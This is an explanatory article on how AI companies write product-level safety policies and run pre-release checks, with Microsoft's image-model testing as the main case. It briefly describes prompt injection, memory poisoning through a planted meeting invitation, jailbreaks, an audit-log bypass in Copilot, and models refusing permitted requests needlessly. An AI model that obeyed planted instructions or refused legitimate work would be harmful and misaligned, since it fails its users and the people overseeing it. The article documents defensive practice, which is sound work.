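# Product-level safety policies and the checks AI products pass before release

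## What a product-level safety policy is

A product-level safety policy is a written set of rules on what one artificial intelligence (AI) product may and may not output or do. Companies that build chatbots, image generators and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as sending email) write these policies alongside broader documents, such as public statements of values and terms of use. Staff test each product against its policy, and someone then decides whether to release it.

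### Model, platform and product

The rules belong to a product because a product is more than the model inside it. A model is the trained system that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. A platform is the service through which developers reach a model and build on it. A product is what a person opens and uses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one model, MAI-Image-2, that appears at all three levels. It makes pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft offers it to developers through a platform called Foundry and to the public in an application, Bing Image Creator. The company's teams added separate safeguards in each place because developers and ordinary users work with the model in different ways.

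Testing the model alone would miss much of what users encounter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and enforcement as parts of the system outside the model. Microsoft says that a single application may combine several models, some from other companies.

Products also differ in what counts as harm. In its safety guidance for developers, Google imagines one app that suggests family activities and another that summarises users' ideas for science fiction stories. The family app might well ban violent content, while the fiction app may want to allow it because many science fiction stories contain violence. A company could run both apps on the same model. If it trained the model never to describe violence, the fiction app couldn't summarise many of its users' ideas, and if it set no rule at all, families would have no protection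 from violent content. The company therefore has to set the rule for each product separately.

Google wants such rules in fine detail, with exceptions and examples, because people use the policy to label training data and later to judge test results. If two testers read the same story about a pirate raid and cannot agree whether it is "violent", the score depends on the testers as much as on the app. For example, one of Google's sample policies bars an application from reciting private individuals' email addresses, credit card numbers or social security numbers. Another bars content that helps people get gambling, pharmaceuticals or fireworks. A pharmacy could hardly adopt that rule unchanged for its own assistant, and Google tells developers to use only the samples that fit their case.

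Some real product-level policies are public. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover the company's general-purpose assistant under six headings, including threats to child safety and harmful factual inaccuracies. Their rules on violence fall between those of the two imaginary apps. Gemini should not produce gratuitous gore, real or fictional, but reviewers weigh artistic, educational, documentary and scientific context. Google acknowledges that Gemini will sometimes break the guidelines because its responses vary each time and users can approach it in limitless ways.

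### The tiers of written policy

Product rules sit near the bottom of a stack of documents. The names vary between companies, but the usual tiers, from the most general to the most particular, are these:

| Tier | What it governs | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | The values that all of a company's AI work must serve | The public, and staff in search of general direction |
| Internal standard | The requirements that every team in the company must meet | Product teams and the people who review their work |
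| Frontier safety framework | Severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and the safeguards those risks call for | Safety researchers, senior managers, regulators |
| Behaviour specification | How a model should respond, including when instructions conflict | Staff who train and test models, developers, interested outsiders |
| Usage policy | What customers and users may do with the company's AI | Customers and users |
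| Product-level policy | What one product may and may not output or do | The team that builds the product, its testers, sometimes the public |
| Feature rule | What one function inside a product may do, and when it must stop for approval | The feature's designers and engineers |

The top of the stack is very general. For example, Microsoft publishes the principle that AI systems should be understandable, but no reviewer could fail a product on that sentence alone. A tester can check the rules at the bottom in minutes. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Chrome feature that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on websites. The agent must get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login credentials.

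Usage policies restrict what users may do with a product, while product-level policies set out what the product itself should and should not produce, though the two cover much the same subjects. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits users from generating content that facilitates self-harm, and under the Gemini guidelines the app should not give instructions for self-harm. A user who tries to get such instructions breaks the usage policy even if the app refuses. If the app supplies them, it fails its own product policy, whatever the user intended. Pre-release checks look mainly for failures of the product policy. Google makes the same distinction in other guidance to developers, under which a team should define both violations and good output for its own product, in addition to the company-wide list of prohibited uses.

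A behaviour specification covers the model across every product that uses it. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, separates hard rules from defaults, and developers and users can override only the defaults. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, under the October 2026 revision, OpenAI sets the limits, developers steer their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The maker of the family app can therefore forbid violence that the specification would permit.

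The specification is also a target, and OpenAI said of the October revision that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Product teams therefore cannot rely on the published text as a description of the model's behaviour, which is a large part of the case for testing each product.

Not every document is deduced from the one above it. In *Layered Governance in AI Labs*, Nallagundla (2026) compared three documents from the AI company Anthropic: the constitution that sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have, the policy it uses to assess severe risks, and the system card that reports a model's test results. Nallagundla found that Anthropic doesn't fix the boundary of acceptable behaviour in any single place. Each document sets part of the boundary and leaves room for judgment.

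### The vocabulary of checking

A company that rules out violent content in the family-activities app will first want guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model. A guardrail may be a filter that screens requests or answers, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words), or a step at which a person must approve an action. Companies use guardrails together with training. Google, for instance, trains its models to follow its content policies and then adds filters and extra instructions.

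To find out whether all this works, the company runs an evaluation, which is a repeatable test that scores a model or product on a set of prompts or tasks. For the family app, the test might use a thousand requests for rainy-day ideas, some of them edging toward violence, and the score would be the share of answers that break the rule. Because people read slowly, companies often have another AI model, called an automated grader, judge the answers. The company also decides whether a failing score stops the release. If it does, the test is called a blocking evaluation. Otherwise, staff only track the result.

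An evaluation covers the cases its writers thought of. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave and can improvise. A red-teamer might ask the family app for a treasure hunt in which the pirates really hurt someone. Google describes red teaming as a search for risks that standard evaluations might miss. Its content red team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Later tests can use what red-teamers find. For the Chrome agent, Google's engineers start with attacks that security researchers devised and use language models to produce many variations.

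The results go to a launch review, where named people approve, delay or refuse the release. At Google, a forum within its AI research arm, Google DeepMind, approves model releases, while applications go through central risk reviewers and their own forums. An approved product may still have a phased release, in which the company gives it to a small group first and widens access as results come in.

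### Where the practice came from

The rules in a product-level safety policy come from content moderation, the work of deciding what people may post on an online service. Google tells developers that policies for generative AI resemble the content policies they may know from YouTube or its app store, Google Play. The categories of hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous acts carried over easily. Unlike a moderator, who judges what users have posted, an AI company judges what its own system has produced, and it can do some of that judging before anyone uses the product.

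The review before release has a close precursor in software security. In January 2002, after malicious software had spread among newly connected home computers, Microsoft began an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. The initiative led to a development process with a Final Security Review near the end, which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in detail in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. A central security team, independent of the developers, had to judge whether the software was secure enough to release to customers. The review was meant to show managers how well the software would stand up to attack. Lipner and Howard did not treat it as a simple pass or fail, and they called finding every remaining flaw infeasible.

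Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a later guide to the release stage, describes how the decision was made. The security adviser could sign off, sign off with recorded exceptions, or withhold approval, in which case the team had to fix the problem or take it to senior executives. Teams also had to name people who would respond to emergencies, because any software can ship with unknown faults. Modern launch reviews look much like this, and Microsoft now includes its methods for finding threats to AI agents in both its security process and its AI standard.

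An AI company cannot follow one rule from the older security guide, which barred any release with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity. Google releases Gemini knowing that it will sometimes break the guidelines, so a reviewer has to ask how often and how badly it does so, and which violations the guardrails catch.

The top tier came from public argument over how AI should be used. In June 2018 Google announced seven principles for its AI work. More than 4,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a military project that used AI to assess drone footage, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Microsoft had its own principles by 2019, when it drew on them for the first version of its internal standard. That year it also began reviewing what it calls sensitive uses, such as systems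 that could affect a person's legal status or cause serious injury.

### In what sense the check is final

The product check is the last decision before users are exposed to the product. A fault found before then delays the company, but after release it can harm people outside the company, and the company may not be able to undo that harm.

The pre-release check is only one step in a longer process. In *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, Google calls responsible deployment "not a single event" and describes it as running from early research to monitoring after launch. Phased release also splits the release decision into several. In late March 2026, Microsoft gave early users access to Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars. It opened the agent to general customers in June, so it had about three months of real use to learn from before the wider release.

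Some faults surface only after release. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving the expected entry in a customer's audit log. Because a second system had recorded the activity, Microsoft could search more than 90 million security records for signs of harm. It found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and it repaired the logging. A company can respond to such faults by patching a product, narrowing what it does or withdrawing it, but it needs the records and staff in place before launch.

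### Kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the companies, because only they see the internal rules, test results and review discussions. They publish a good deal. Google, for example, says in *Responsible AI* that it has issued a transparency report every year since 2019. Independent analysis, such as Nallagundla's, tends to rest on the same material. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and how it wants its process to run, but weaker evidence of what happened before a particular launch. They are also selective, sometimes openly so. OpenAI states that the Model Spec does not contain every internal policy distinction. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, which shows the scale of the work but not how often a review changed a product.

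Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps. Theory can show when several imperfect checks combine into a strong one and when they fail together. Experimenters can change the wording of a rule or the conditions of a test and measure the effect on a model's behaviour, though usually outside a real launch. Case reports describe real decisions, most often ones that went badly enough to become public. People who have run reviews can describe pressures that official accounts leave out, but each describes only what one person saw at one company. Outside testers are independent, but they often need the company's permission to test a model. Google, for example, chose to give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model. Regulators may be able to demand records, but they tend to get involved after the release.

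## How companies turn principles into product rules

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each start with a short statement of values and need to turn it into rules that a tester can apply to a single reply. Microsoft groups its requirements by what a team is building, Google mainly by the kind of harm it wants to prevent, and OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. Anthropic puts more weight than OpenAI on the character it wants its model to have.

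### Microsoft: requirements by layer and scenario

Microsoft introduced its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019, revised it in 2022, and added requirements for generative AI in 2023. Over the next two years, it issued separate guidance on products that remember their users, agents that operate a computer, and other new capabilities. A team building a chatbot with memory would have had to look for its requirements in several documents. Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard with help from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) outlines the new design.

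The Standard now has two chapters. The Developer Chapter applies to teams that build AI technology, including systems that Microsoft builds for one customer. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application. Suppose Microsoft's recruiters buy an assistant that summarises job applications. They can't retrain it, but they can decide who uses it and for which decisions, so they need different rules from the people who built it.

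The Developer Chapter has separate core requirements for models, platform services and applications. The first requirement in each category is to "know" the technology, meaning the team must identify which capabilities or uses call for further checks. These trigger scenario requirements for cases such as frontier models, AI agents or sensitive interactions. A tool that summarises documents might have to meet only the core requirements for applications. If its makers let it send email, the agent requirements also apply. If they turn it into a conversational assistant that remembers people from week to week, the requirements for sensitive interactions apply too. Microsoft can therefore add rules for a new capability without rewriting the ones that every team already follows.

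The new Sensitive Interactions Policy sets requirements for products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent anthropomorphic behaviour (behaviour that makes the system seem human), set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and give young people stronger protection. For its consumer products, Microsoft lists measures such as system prompts, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm"), set responses to suicidal thoughts, age-based access limits, and parental controls.

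An engineer who reads "prevent anthropomorphic behaviour" must still work out, for example, whether the assistant may write "I'm happy for you" or bring up a user's birthday unprompted. Microsoft's policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain guidance that translates such requirements into instructions for engineers, and a team would presumably look there for answers.

Microsoft covers severe risks in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it first published in February 2025 and revised early in 2026. The revision clarifies how Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Microsoft wrote the Standard's requirements for models so that a team following them would also satisfy the framework.

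### Google: separate policies for separate harms

Google revised its AI Principles in 2025. Under these principles, it has separate rules for content and for severe risk. The content rules cover areas such as child safety, sexual content and medical information. The rules on severe risk are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which defines Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model would reach one recent threshold, for manipulation, if it could systematically and substantially manipulate the people it talks to in a way that someone could misuse to cause harm on a severe scale.

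A chatbot could harm a lonely person by flattering them into talking until four every morning. The model behind it might still fall far short of Google's threshold, since nobody is using it to manipulate people on a large scale, so a product rule would have to prevent the harm.

Two recent Google features have very different rules, even though they use the same family of models. In Chrome, a second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't fit the user's request. Google also restricts the agent to data related to its task, and a classifier checks every page for prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. Personal Intelligence lets Gemini draw on a person's own data. Its main rules let users decide whether to connect each new source, hold a conversation without personalisation, and have their activity deleted automatically.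 These controls address concerns about what Gemini remembers, which a veto on website actions would do little to resolve.

Google applies stricter protections to users under 18. It also expands products into new languages and regions in phases to leave time for safety work on each.

### OpenAI: one specification with ranked rules

OpenAI puts many of its public rules into a single behaviour specification, the Model Spec. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule one of five levels of authority:

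| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example from the October 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Support the user's ties to other people |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | The developer, explicitly | Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis |
| User | The developer or user, explicitly | Respond supportively when someone discusses their mental health |
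| Guideline | The developer or user, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

A user can override the guideline on swearing without mentioning it, for example by asking for a realistic pirate. OpenAI can set product-level rules at the system level by sending different instructions to different products or to users of different ages.

Rules also limit how often the model refuses. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, states that one chapter, "Stay in bounds", should contain every reason for refusing a request. A tester can therefore mark a needless refusal as a fault. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model breaks the rules if it first makes the user justify the business ethically.

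On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It defines human agency, for example, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference for predictable hours that the person mentioned earlier, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

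OpenAI's updated Model Spec changed its headings more than its rules. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The rule that the model must control and disclose side effects, such as deleting files when asked to tidy a computer desktop, moved from root level, where nobody could switch it off, to user level, where a person can explicitly override it. According to an AI model that thezvi consulted, this made no functional difference because users could already authorise such effects. OpenAI also added a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

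Thezvi's main criticism is that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor a human reader what to do in a difficult case. This is a serious objection by OpenAI's own standard, since the company wants examples to sit near "an important decision boundary". The lack of difficult examples also affects product testers, who rarely need help with easy cases.

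In December 2025 OpenAI added another layer of rules for minors, the Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers or to help them conceal harm, and it should encourage them to involve trusted adults when there is a credible risk. CIOL's *ChatGPT Updates Model Rules to Strengthen Teen Safety Online* reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI also extended its teen protections to products including group chats, the Atlas browser and the Sora video app.

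To apply these rules, the product has to identify which users are teenagers. OpenAI began introducing a system that estimates age from cues in the conversation, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*. If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the model may follow the adult rules perfectly and still fail that user. A team that tests only how the model treats known teenagers would miss this error.

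### Anthropic: character and rules

Besides its constitution for Claude, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy for severe risks and a usage policy for customers. Thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's specification, and thinks the October 2026 revision widened the gap.

Rules about specific actions are easier to test than descriptions of character. A single reply can break the rule "Never tell users that you love them more than their friends do," but a tester would need many conversations to judge whether a model has the character described by "Care about the user's whole life." A model with a well-trained character might, however, cope with a situation that no rule-writer foresaw. A company that chooses the constitutional approach still needs narrower rules for its products, because launch reviewers need something they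 can score.

### One requirement from principle to test

The example below involves a lonely person who talks every evening to the chatbot in an imaginary companion app. OpenAI's and Microsoft's public documents cover only part of how a general principle becomes a working safeguard, so the example combines their published material with invented steps.

| Step | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | OpenAI will not allow the use of its models to undermine human autonomy | Documented |
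| Internal standard | Microsoft requires boundaries against emotional entanglement | Documented in summary |
| Behaviour rule | OpenAI's model must support the user's ties to other people | Documented, October 2025 |
| Product rule | The companion never asks a user to choose it over a friend | Illustrative |
| Allowed and forbidden replies | Answers to a user who wants to give up on friends | Documented, October 2025 |
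| Test prompts | 600 conversations with isolated users | Illustrative |
| Filter threshold | The score at which the app shows a crisis message | Illustrative |

The behaviour rule forbids any relationship "that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The worked examples show that the rule still allows companion chatbots. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the model may reply warmly and say that such feelings are fine if they don't lead to withdrawal from real life. It breaks the rule if it returns the feelings and claims to see the user as nobody else could. If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model should sympathise, warn that isolation may make things worse, and ask whether the friends know how the user feels. It breaks the rule if it agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on it.

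Examples show what a general rule permits in practice, good or bad, as readers discovered when Meta's internal chatbot rules leaked in 2025. They also show why a grader can't rely on a list of approved phrases, since the same reply can suit one user and not another. In OpenAI's October 2025 text, one user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress. A gentle question about whether this might be coincidence counts as a good reply. When another user with the same belief is becoming frightened, OpenAI marks the identical reply as having "minor issues" because it doesn't address the distress.

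The imaginary team now has to write its tests, and some tools exist for this. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals use a small number of examples to cover as many of the specification's statements as possible. Microsoft has an internal system that breaks a risk into parts, generates test requests and labels the results, with experts involved. It has also released ASSERT, a free framework that turns written behaviour rules into tests. The team might use such a tool to write 600 conversations, varying the user's age, how isolated the user seems and how much the app remembers from earlier weeks.

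However, the tests can't measure exactly what the rule forbids. A person's desire for human company fades over months, which no single reply can show. The team has to grade something visible in a reply instead, perhaps whether it discourages contact with another person or claims a bond that no human could match. An app could pass all 600 conversations on that question while some of its users stopped seeing their friends. The automated grader may also be wrong. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant gaps in the validity of such grading, and that common methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. An industry group that includes Microsoft is still discussing how to define and measure such psychosocial risks.

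The last step is choosing a numerical threshold. Suppose the app has a filter that scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for signs of crisis and shows a helpline message when the score is above the threshold. Of 100,000 conversations a day, 500 involve someone in real danger. With the threshold at 0.8, the filter catches 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 other conversations. At 0.5, it catches 450 but wrongly flags 5,000. Lowering the threshold therefore shows the message in 150 more conversations a day where someone is in danger and 4,800 more where no one is. The principle at the top of the table doesn't determine which threshold is better, so choosing one is a policy decision. A company that has its board review the principles but leaves the threshold to one engineer is scrutinizing the wrong decision.

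### When rules conflict

OpenAI has published a procedure for resolving conflicts between instructions. The model first collects every instruction that might apply, from the Model Spec and the conversation, and gives each one the authority of its source. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with one that has more authority, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that looks like a mistake, and follows the rest. Text in web pages and files normally has no authority, which is meant to stop attackers from using it to give the model instructions.

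Suppose the companion app's developer writes a character who is sarcastic, loves jazz and sulks whenever the user mentions friends. The model should keep the sarcasm and the love of jazz but drop the sulking, because it clashes with a root-level rule.

Conflicts between instructions at the same level are harder on vulnerable people. In one example from the October 2026 text, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, but it should place the order if the user explicitly cancels the earlier instruction. Thezvi would let people make such limits harder to cancel. The same problem arises in a companion app when someone sets a midnight limit and then asks to keep talking at 1 a.m. OpenAI's answer respects the user's present choice, but people set such limits because they expect to choose badly later.

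Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. For an agent about to send an email, inaction means not sending it. Inaction is harder to define in a conversation with someone who has just mentioned suicide, where OpenAI treats changing the subject as a violation.

OpenAI adds a separate priority for teenagers, which puts safety before every other objective. Microsoft has tried to prevent one kind of conflict by building the demands of its separate policies into the Standard's scenario requirements.

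A company can also make different promises for its own products and for those of its customers. OpenAI's red lines apply wherever anyone uses its models. Its promise that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information covers only its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to make the same promise but doesn't require it, so two companion apps built on the same model could make different commitments to their users.

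### Exceptions and revisions

The overrides in the Model Spec are exceptions that OpenAI planned for. OpenAI has limited its own use of them by promising never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

It is harder to find out whether a product team can get permission to break an internal rule. Microsoft says responsibility for its AI Standard lies with a council under its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, which meets quarterly, and with senior managers in each division, who oversee the work with help from staff "champions" in the product groups. Microsoft's older software security process included recorded exceptions. The company mentions none in its outline of the new AI Standard, so it may forbid exceptions or may just not have described them.

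OpenAI has been more open about how it revises its rules. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. Most changes start with public feedback, problems staff notice in testing, changes to other policies, or new products. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

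OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The release notes show how new products and concerns drove the changes. OpenAI added the rule on side effects in September 2025, after it released an agent that could act on websites. It added the rule on real-world ties that October, the principles for minors in December, and further guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. Test suites become outdated just as quickly. Tests written in September 2026 would have treated the rule on side effects as one that users could not waive, which was no longer true a month later.

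Microsoft also considers the law when it revises its rules, and it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rebuilding the Standard. It has a programme in which staff give early guidance to teams building capabilities that no formal policy covers yet, and that guidance may later become a requirement. Google's threshold for manipulation developed similarly, from the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

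### How much the companies publish

OpenAI has published the most detail about how a model should answer a particular request, and its Model Spec is in the public domain. It keeps some of its more detailed policies private, partly because a rule against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. Google publishes its rules for the Gemini app and its usage policy. Microsoft has published its Frontier Governance Framework but describes its Sensitive Interactions Policy in only a few sentences of its transparency report. An outsider could use OpenAI's examples to test a chatbot for emotional manipulation, but to test one against Microsoft's summary, they would first have to guess exactly what the company forbids.

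A detailed rule makes a company easier to criticise, but it isn't evidence that anyone follows the rule. In OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, newer models comply more often than older ones. OpenAI considers the improvement real, though it acknowledges that judging old models by new rules has a small effect. The evals test models, so they don't show whether a product team wrote the tests it should have or acted on a bad score.

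Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed a course on business conduct that includes responsible AI, and that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the risks of AI agents. These figures also don't show whether a team that shipped a companion app, for example, had read the Sensitive Interactions Policy.

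## How a pre-release check runs, from risk sorting to sign-off

A pre-release check begins with questions about what a product can do and ends with a decision on whether to release it, and to whom. In between, the team tests the product, fixes the faults it finds and tests again. Microsoft's published account of this procedure is fuller than Google's and covers several products from their first tests to release.

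### Sorting products by risk

Before a team can test a product, it has to know what the product contains. Suppose a team at Microsoft wants to add an assistant to a calendar app. The assistant has a model that reads requests, a memory of past conversations and permission to move meetings, and each can fail in a different way. Microsoft keeps inventories of its models and services, which help reviewers examine such components separately. It also keeps a central catalogue of dozens of risks, in categories such as security, privacy and psychosocial harm.

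For an agent, the team also does threat modelling, working out in advance how an attacker or an accident could make the system do harm. Microsoft's method covers misuse of tools, agents that gain more access than they should, agents that interfere with one another, and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information for the agent to remember. For example, an attacker might hide text in a meeting invitation so that a calendar assistant wrongly remembers that its user always accepts calls from a certain salesperson.

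Someone on the team then answers a small set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements the product must meet. Microsoft has not published the questions, but "Can the assistant send messages?" would be a factual one, while "Is the assistant risky?" would require a judgment that many engineers are not in a position to make. With this method, people without expertise in AI risk can start a review, and simple products don't have to meet requirements meant for complicated ones. The selection depends heavily on the answers, however. If the team says that the assistant has no memory because memory is due in the next version, the software may select too few requirements, and someone has to notice when the next version arrives. Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting but does not explain how they work.

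Microsoft would struggle to manage its reviews without some kind of sorting. It carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, and about 30% of them involved agents. In 2024 it carried out more than 1,300, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Some of the 2024 reviews covered changes to existing products, such as a newer model or support for another language, rather than new products.

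Some products get a closer review under the Sensitive Uses programme, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory could
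- restrict or undermine human rights, as a camera system that discourages people from assembling in public could

Misuse counts in deciding whether a product needs review, so a team can't avoid the review by describing an innocent purpose. Microsoft received more than 450 of these cases in the year to June 2026, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% involved agents or similar automation, and nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for a particular customer.

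Microsoft forbids some uses outright. For instance, it cannot deploy another company's AI application for a use in a restricted category. Other uses are "unsupported". Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes these as uses that people could foreseeably try, but that the team either did not design or test the system for or advises customers against.

The sorting also determines who red-teams the product. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tests AI that the company designates as high risk. Product teams generally do the manual red teaming for everything else, and reviewers look at their work before launch. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, up from 67 in 2024. Even if every operation had covered a different product, that would be about one for every 25 cases now reviewed each year. Most teams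 therefore test their own work, and a wrong answer to an early question could leave a risky product without independent testing.

### Measuring and repairing

Microsoft automates much of its testing. One AI model plays a hostile user and tries to get a forbidden answer from the product. An automated grader then labels each conversation using instructions from human experts. Staff compare the grader's labels with those of human reviewers and adjust its instructions where necessary. The calendar team would get a rate, such as the share of conversations in which its assistant broke a particular rule.

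Outsiders rarely see these rates. One exception is Phi-4, a family of small models that includes one able to process speech. Microsoft's testers found that the speech model inferred sensitive traits from a speaker's voice, such as personality or country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. When the team added a system message telling the model not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. The model itself did not change, and Microsoft released it openly, so a developer who downloads it can leave the message out.

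For the earlier Phi-3 models, Microsoft reports that several rounds of repair cut harmful content by an average of 75%. A reviewer would also want to know the actual rates, since a 75% cut could mean a drop from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. The team also used XSTest, a public test that measures needless refusals as well as justified ones. Without such a test, a model that refused everything could get a perfect safety score.

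Red-teamers notice faults that nobody thought to measure. After safety training, the Phi-3.5 models scored better across several languages because they refused more harmful requests. But people who tried the models by hand found that they sometimes refused in English when the request was in another language. A grader checking only for harmful content would have marked those refusals as successes.

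Red-teamers' findings can lead to a new guardrail. Before Microsoft launched Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to its assistant, red teams from inside and outside the company attacked the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the application. They tested the application with and without its added safeguards. The product team then measured several risks, including the chance that the system would mimic a real person's voice. In response, Microsoft added a check that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices users can choose.

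### The MAI-Image models

Microsoft's most detailed example is its pair of image generators, MAI-Image-1 (launched in autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (spring 2026). The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children as the main risks. They first filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery out of the training data. Microsoft reasons that a model is less likely to produce detailed images of a kind it has not learned from.

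The team first tested MAI-Image-1 with all the external guardrails switched off. When testers gave it hostile requests, especially jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), it produced some images that broke Microsoft's rules. The result was useful even though nobody planned to release the model in that state. Suppose 1,000 hostile requests produce 80 forbidden images without the filters and eight with them. A test of the finished system alone would find only the eight. By testing both ways, the team would learn that the filters stop nine out of ten forbidden images and that all 80 would get through if the filters failed.

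Next, the team switched on filters that screened the requests and the finished images. The team also had a "prompt enhancer", which rewrites a user's request into a form the generator handles better. Microsoft counts this as an extra layer of protection. The filters worked well overall but let some edge cases through.

The team looked for more of them by running its own collection of hostile requests through the filtered system. The team picked out a small number of images for closer review, most of them mild or ambiguous, and added more detectors to cover such cases.

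A team learns little by testing detectors on the same failures it used to build them. Microsoft next tested its improved filters with a public benchmarking platform, which supplied requests from outside the company. They blocked more images. Microsoft judged the remaining cases highly ambiguous, and some of the images were not unsafe. The result is somewhat reassuring, although Microsoft has acknowledged that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real conditions.

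The final round concerned children. The team found that the model could draw children when a request implied them without mentioning them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". Such a picture is harmless, but the more often the model draws children unprompted, the more likely it is to put one in a worrying scene. The team therefore made the filter more sensitive, though it would also block some harmless pictures and might refuse a parent making a birthday invitation. Microsoft considered this acceptable because harm to children is so serious. The choice is defensible, but the company does not say how many harmless pictures the filter now blocks.

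For MAI-Image-2, the team kept the same basic safeguards. People reviewed more than 2,000 images from private testing and found a very small number that were potentially harmful. These were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, and the team found no pattern in them. The safeguards blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. Microsoft rated the overall risk as low and similar to MAI-Image-1's.

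Microsoft does not say what requests produced the 2,000 images, and ordinary requests would seldom test the filters hard. A sample of that size could also easily miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 images. In addition to the manual review, the developers ran safety tests at scale for the second launch, using a platform they had built after the first. The AI Red Team also took part, according to Microsoft's *MAI Image 2 Model Card*.

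The newer model also makes better pictures. On the card, Microsoft scores it 1201 for photorealistic and cinematic images, against 1104 for MAI-Image-1. A lifelike picture of a violent attack can do more harm than a crude one, so the risk may rise even if the filters fail no more often.

More safeguards depended on where people would use the model. Before offering MAI-Image-2 to developers through Foundry, Microsoft ran central evaluations and then added classifiers, protections against misuse and stricter filtering of images involving children. In Bing Image Creator, the team used tools that help separate doubtful requests from those that are clearly safe or clearly problematic. The app can respond to a doubtful request by giving the model extra instructions instead of refusing, so someone who asks for a battle scene might get one without visible wounds. An AI "image judge" checks the finished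 picture, and users can report anything harmful that gets through.

Assessment teams reviewed the test results and safeguards at every release checkpoint. Microsoft has since produced more versions, including MAI-Image-2e, which is about 22% faster than MAI-Image-2. For its safety evaluation, the *MAI Image 2e Model Card* refers readers to the MAI-Image-2 card, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated the tests on the faster model.

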